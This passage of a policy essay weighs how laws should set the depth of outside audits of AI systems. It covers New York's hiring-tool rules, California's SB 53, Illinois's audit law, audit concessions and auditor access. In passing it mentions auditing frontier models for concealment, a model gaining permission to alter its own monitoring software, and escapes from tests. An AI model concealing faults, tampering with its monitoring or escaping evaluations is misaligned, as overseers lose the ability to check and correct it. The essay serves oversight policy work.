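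New York City weakened its hiring law before it took effect. The statute covered tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2022) objected that the city's draft rules counted a tool only if its output was the sole factor, outweighed every other factor, or overruled conclusions based on other factors. The final rules kept this approach. An employer that gives a tool's CV score 40% of the weight and a test and an interview 30% each needs an audit. An employer that weights all three equally normally doesn't, even though a low CV score can still lead to rejection.

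The state comptroller's critical review is making enforcement of that law tougher, even though there has been no disaster. DLA Piper tells employers that they may face penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. But the definition is still narrow, so even perfect enforcement wouldn't reach the employer that uses equal weights.

The most encouraging case is frontier AI law itself. California's SB 53 did not require audits, but it required companies to publish safety frameworks, and nine months later Illinois enacted a law under which auditors check such frameworks. California and New York, however, have not enacted proposals to add outside checks to their own laws.

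These cases are a biased sample, since people remember scandals better than audit rules that stayed weak and drew little attention. Rules can also stay weak because, as Casper and colleagues point out, researchers without deeper access can't easily improve the methods that need it. Shallow audits can therefore keep deeper ones looking impractical.

A light law is therefore more worth accepting if it includes ways to strengthen it later. It could set a review date, let a regulator increase auditors' access without new legislation, and pay for a second team to repeat some audits in more depth. Brundage and colleagues want companies, charities, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of auditors' work. These assessments could show, before an accident does, that a light audit was missing defects.

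### The price of waiting

The political feasibility of audits changes quickly. In October, Johnson (2026) reported in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries wanted mandatory AI audits. Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had proposed the idea in a July essay, which called for a US-led body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. This interest makes outside testing easier to legislate, though companies could offer such a body as a substitute for a law.

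Political feasibility can also fall, so campaigners who wait for a better moment may face worse conditions later. The EU, for example, passed its rules for high-risk systems in 2024 and postponed most of them two years later.

The illustrative calculation changes if campaigners can try again every year with the same odds. The deep bill then has a 30% chance of passing in the first year, 51% by the second and 83% by the fifth. If campaigners hold out for it, audits would detect an average of 49% of defects over five years. The light bill has a 96% chance of passing by the second year, but audits would detect an average of only 38% over the same five years if it is never strengthened. The light bill would lead in total defects detected for the first two years, and the deep bill would overtake it in the third.

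If legislators have about an 18% chance each year of upgrading the light law to the deep one, passing the light law does as well over five years as holding out for the deep one. Passing the light law is therefore a mistake only if it cuts the deep law's yearly chance from 30% to below about 18%, for example because legislators consider the problem solved.

Assuming equal odds each year makes holding out look better than it is, because sponsors leave office and a defeated bill can lose support. Holding out also looks worse if the most dangerous systems will appear in the next two years, when the light law does better.

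### Ten concessions

A concession that only makes audits more expensive is usually worth making to win votes. One that causes auditors to miss some defects may be acceptable if everyone can see what the audit didn't cover. A concession that hides the audit's limits is the hardest to justify, because readers will trust the result too much and legislators will see no need to improve the law.

| Concession | Main effect | Worth accepting? |
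|---|---|---|
| On-site review | Adds cost | Yes, if auditors have search tools and enough time |
| Delayed start | Leaves defects undetected until the start date | Yes, with a fixed date in the law |
| High thresholds | Hides defects at exempt companies | Yes for companies with weaker models, no for equally capable rivals |
| Sampling | Hides some rare defects | Yes, if the auditor draws the sample and states its size |
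| Confidential reports | Hides the reasoning from the public | Yes, if regulators get everything and the public learns the audit's scope and limits |
| Developer redaction | Can hide both defects and limits | Only if an outsider can review and reverse it |
| Developer-set questions | Hides whatever the questions leave out | No, unless the auditor can add questions |
| Compliance-only scope | Hides dangers that the rules don't cover | Yes as a first step, if the report states this clearly |
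| Liability protection for developers | Can leave victims of missed defects without compensation | Not in return for a light audit |
| Preemption | Blocks stronger state audits | Only if the federal audit is at least as deep and has already started |

Accepting a delay can be worthwhile if it secures a deeper audit. Over five years, a deep audit that starts after two years detects an average of 48% of defects, while a light audit that starts at once detects 40%. Over periods shorter than four years, the light audit is better. California's abandoned audit clause shows that a long delay doesn't always win enough support, but that delay would have ended on a known date, whereas a narrow access clause stays in force until somebody changes it.

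When auditors review only a sample of records, it matters who chooses the sample. Suppose a frontier developer has 10,000 records of safety decisions, and in 20 of them managers overruled the safety team. An auditor who picks 500 records at random has a 64% chance of seeing at least one of the 20, and would need about 1,400 for a 95% chance. If the developer picks the 500, it can leave out all 20. A law that allows sampling should therefore give auditors a complete index of the records to choose from, which is a small burden on the developer.

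Letting developers set the questions is more harmful than it looks, because honest answers can give the impression that nothing else is wrong. For example, the seven questions agreed for the Hugging Face investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define the criteria and adjust the scope as problems emerge, while companies get a chance to correct factual errors. Developers could still propose questions. If they refused to answer a question the auditor had added, the report could record the refusal as a scope limitation.

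A compliance-only audit is a reasonable first step when the alternative is no audit, provided that nobody calls it a safety certificate. A commentary in Fortune (2026) objects that the organisations building AI models also decide what counts as passing. That remains true when an outside auditor checks a company against the company's own framework. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, the Great American AI Act draft and Anthropic's proposal would have a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, decide which safety outcomes developers must achieve, while OpenAI's proposal would have it set only the audit methods. Fathom prefers outcome standards because they specify how safe a system must be. It promotes independent verification organisations (IVOs), so it has a stake in the answer, but the distinction is useful because a law that sets only methods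 can produce careful audits against a low standard.

Liability protection is the easiest concession to give for too little in return. Under the voluntary model that Fathom describes, companies that opt in to verification gain "legal clarity" as well as a trusted signal. If passing an audit provided a legal defence, a light audit would extend it to 60 of the 100 defective systems in the example, and a deep audit would extend it to 20. Developers would then have less reason to look for the defects that the audit missed.

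In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) wants lawmakers to require liability insurance instead of relying on auditors chosen by developers. An insurer that misjudges a risk loses its own capital, so it has a reason to demand access and to charge more if the developer refuses. But a catastrophe could cost more than any insurer can pay, which weakens that incentive for the risks that frontier AI laws target. Some insurers would also rather exclude AI risks from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide soon whether to let them.

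Legal protection for auditors and researchers should be considered separately from protection for developers. The NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, suggests that independent evaluation may need both legal liability, perhaps for auditors, and protection from liability, perhaps for researchers. Brundage and colleagues propose protection for good-faith auditing that follows established best practices. Auditors should be protected from developers' lawsuits when they honestly report a defect, but remain liable if they sign a report without doing the work.

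Preemption does the most to reduce the chance of later improvement. If a light federal audit requirement displaced state laws, only Congress could strengthen the rules, and the yearly chance of an upgrade in the five-year calculation could easily fall below 18%. A preemption clause that expires after a few years does less harm, as does a federal law that sets a minimum and lets states require more.

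### Four ways to set the depth of access

Once a legislature has settled the scope of an audit, it must still decide how much access to give auditors. It can fix tiers of access in advance, entitle auditors to whatever access is reasonably necessary, require them to try less intrusive methods first, or expand their access after an incident or a suspicious finding.

| Method | Who decides | Main advantage | Where it fails |
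|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tiers by risk | Legislature or regulator, in advance | Auditors needn't argue for anything on the list | The list goes out of date, or a system is in the wrong tier |
| Whatever is reasonably necessary | Developer and auditor, then perhaps a court | Adapts to any system | A dispute can outlast the audit |
| Lighter means first | The auditor, who must justify each step | Exposes the fewest secrets | Well-hidden faults give no reason to look deeper |
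| Deeper access after a trigger | Whoever judges that the trigger has occurred | Saves deep audits for likely problems | Faults that cause no alarm escape |

Fixed tiers are the hardest for a developer to resist, but the right tier depends on the audit question and even on the model. Goyal and colleagues therefore recommend specifying access, data and computing power together for each audit objective. An audit for bias in the CV-screening tool could require exact scores, several thousand test CVs and the training data, but not the weights. An audit for concealment by a frontier model could require activations, permission to fine-tune, and enough computing power and time to use both. A regulator can update such lists more easily than a legislature can.

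The "reasonably necessary" standard works better if a neutral party can rule quickly on disputes. Casper and colleagues suggest letting a developer object to a specific request and have a third party decide. Their suggestion concerns requests that could reveal a model's weights, but the same process could cover documents and interviews. The developer would have the burden of objecting, whereas the EU's last-resort rule makes the examiner prove that no other method would work. If the developer had to hand over the material unless it won a ruling within, say, five working days, it would gain nothing by stalling.

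Giving auditors deeper access only after a trigger is attractive because few people can do deep audits. In the example, the light audit flags 85 systems, 40 of them defective. If deep audits detect the usual 80% of defects, deep audits of those 85 systems would confirm 32 of the 40. Auditing all 1,000 systems in depth would detect 80. The triggered scheme finds two-fifths as many defects with less than a tenth of the deep audits, but 60 defective systems would never get a deep audit.

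Deep audits of some randomly chosen systems would reduce that problem. If the regulator picked one in ten of the 915 systems with clean reports, it would need about 92 more deep audits, which would find about five more defects. That is a poor yield, but the regulator could use the result to estimate roughly how many defects the light audits were missing. Developers would also know that a clean light audit might be followed by a deep one.

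If auditors get more access only after an incident, their access depends on how the law defines one. According to Goyal and colleagues, the Hugging Face breach didn't trigger mandatory reporting under California's SB 53, partly because the law's definition of catastrophic risk covers only model behaviour outside an evaluation. If the same definition had controlled auditors' access, the breach wouldn't have given them access to any files, even though it was the best-known AI accident of the year. An incident clause should cover escapes from tests and serious near misses, even when nobody is hurt.

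Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine slow-changing things, such as governance, periodically and to hold extra reviews after new releases and serious incidents. Automated monitoring would cover fast-changing things, such as how a public model responds. Each finding would list the conditions it depends on and would lapse when they no longer hold. For example, a finding that an in-house frontier model can't alter its own monitoring software would lapse when an engineer gave the model new permissions.

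The four methods work best in combination. The law can guarantee a minimum for every audit, including interviews, and let auditors request anything else that is reasonably necessary, subject to a quick ruling. Incidents, suspicious findings and random selection can then trigger access to the model's internals. It still makes sense for auditors to plan to use less intrusive methods first, but this shouldn't be a condition of access.

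### Where the recommendations conflict

Casper and colleagues, Brundage and colleagues, and the Center for Democracy & Technology all want outside assessment of AI, but they would accept different compromises.

Casper and colleagues mainly demand that auditors disclose their access and methods, and that they get more access when an audit is meant to provide more scrutiny. They set no minimum for any particular kind of company. A light audit could meet both demands if the auditors stated its limits clearly and nobody relied on it where the risks required a more thorough one.

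In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues set a minimum of AAL-1 for all frontier AI and, soon, AAL-2 for the leading companies. They also want governments to make audits a condition of buying AI. AAL-1 doesn't include white-box access, so by Casper and colleagues' reasoning it could create false confidence about hidden faults. Stephen Casper is also a listed author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, although the paper states that being listed doesn't imply agreement with every claim. Putting the assurance level and its limits on the front page of each audit report would resolve much of the conflict.

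The Center for Democracy & Technology lists eight factors required for effective third-party assessment and worries more about building the wrong system than about building one too slowly. It warns that a badly designed regime could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. Brundage and colleagues also want high standards, but they treat the lack of audits as urgent and call for a rapid increase in the number of auditors. In terms of the five-year calculation, they give more weight to the first two years, while the Center gives more to whether the law can be improved afterwards.

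They also differ over which systems deserve attention. Brundage and colleagues' *Frontier AI Auditing* concentrates on frontier developers, though it includes harms such as addiction to AI and the encouragement of self-harm. The Center for Democracy & Technology stresses that it is hard to predict how people will use a system, and its survey of proposals covers simple tools as well as advanced models. An audit law limited to frontier developers could meet every technical demand in *Frontier AI Auditing* without helping a woman whom the CV-screening tool rejects because of a career break.

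Illinois's law falls short of all three sets of recommendations. It doesn't require auditors to list what the developer withheld, assign an assurance level to the result, or judge whether the developer's promises are good enough. The first two requirements would be easy to add. The third would reopen the dispute that the bill's supporters avoided by accepting a compliance audit.
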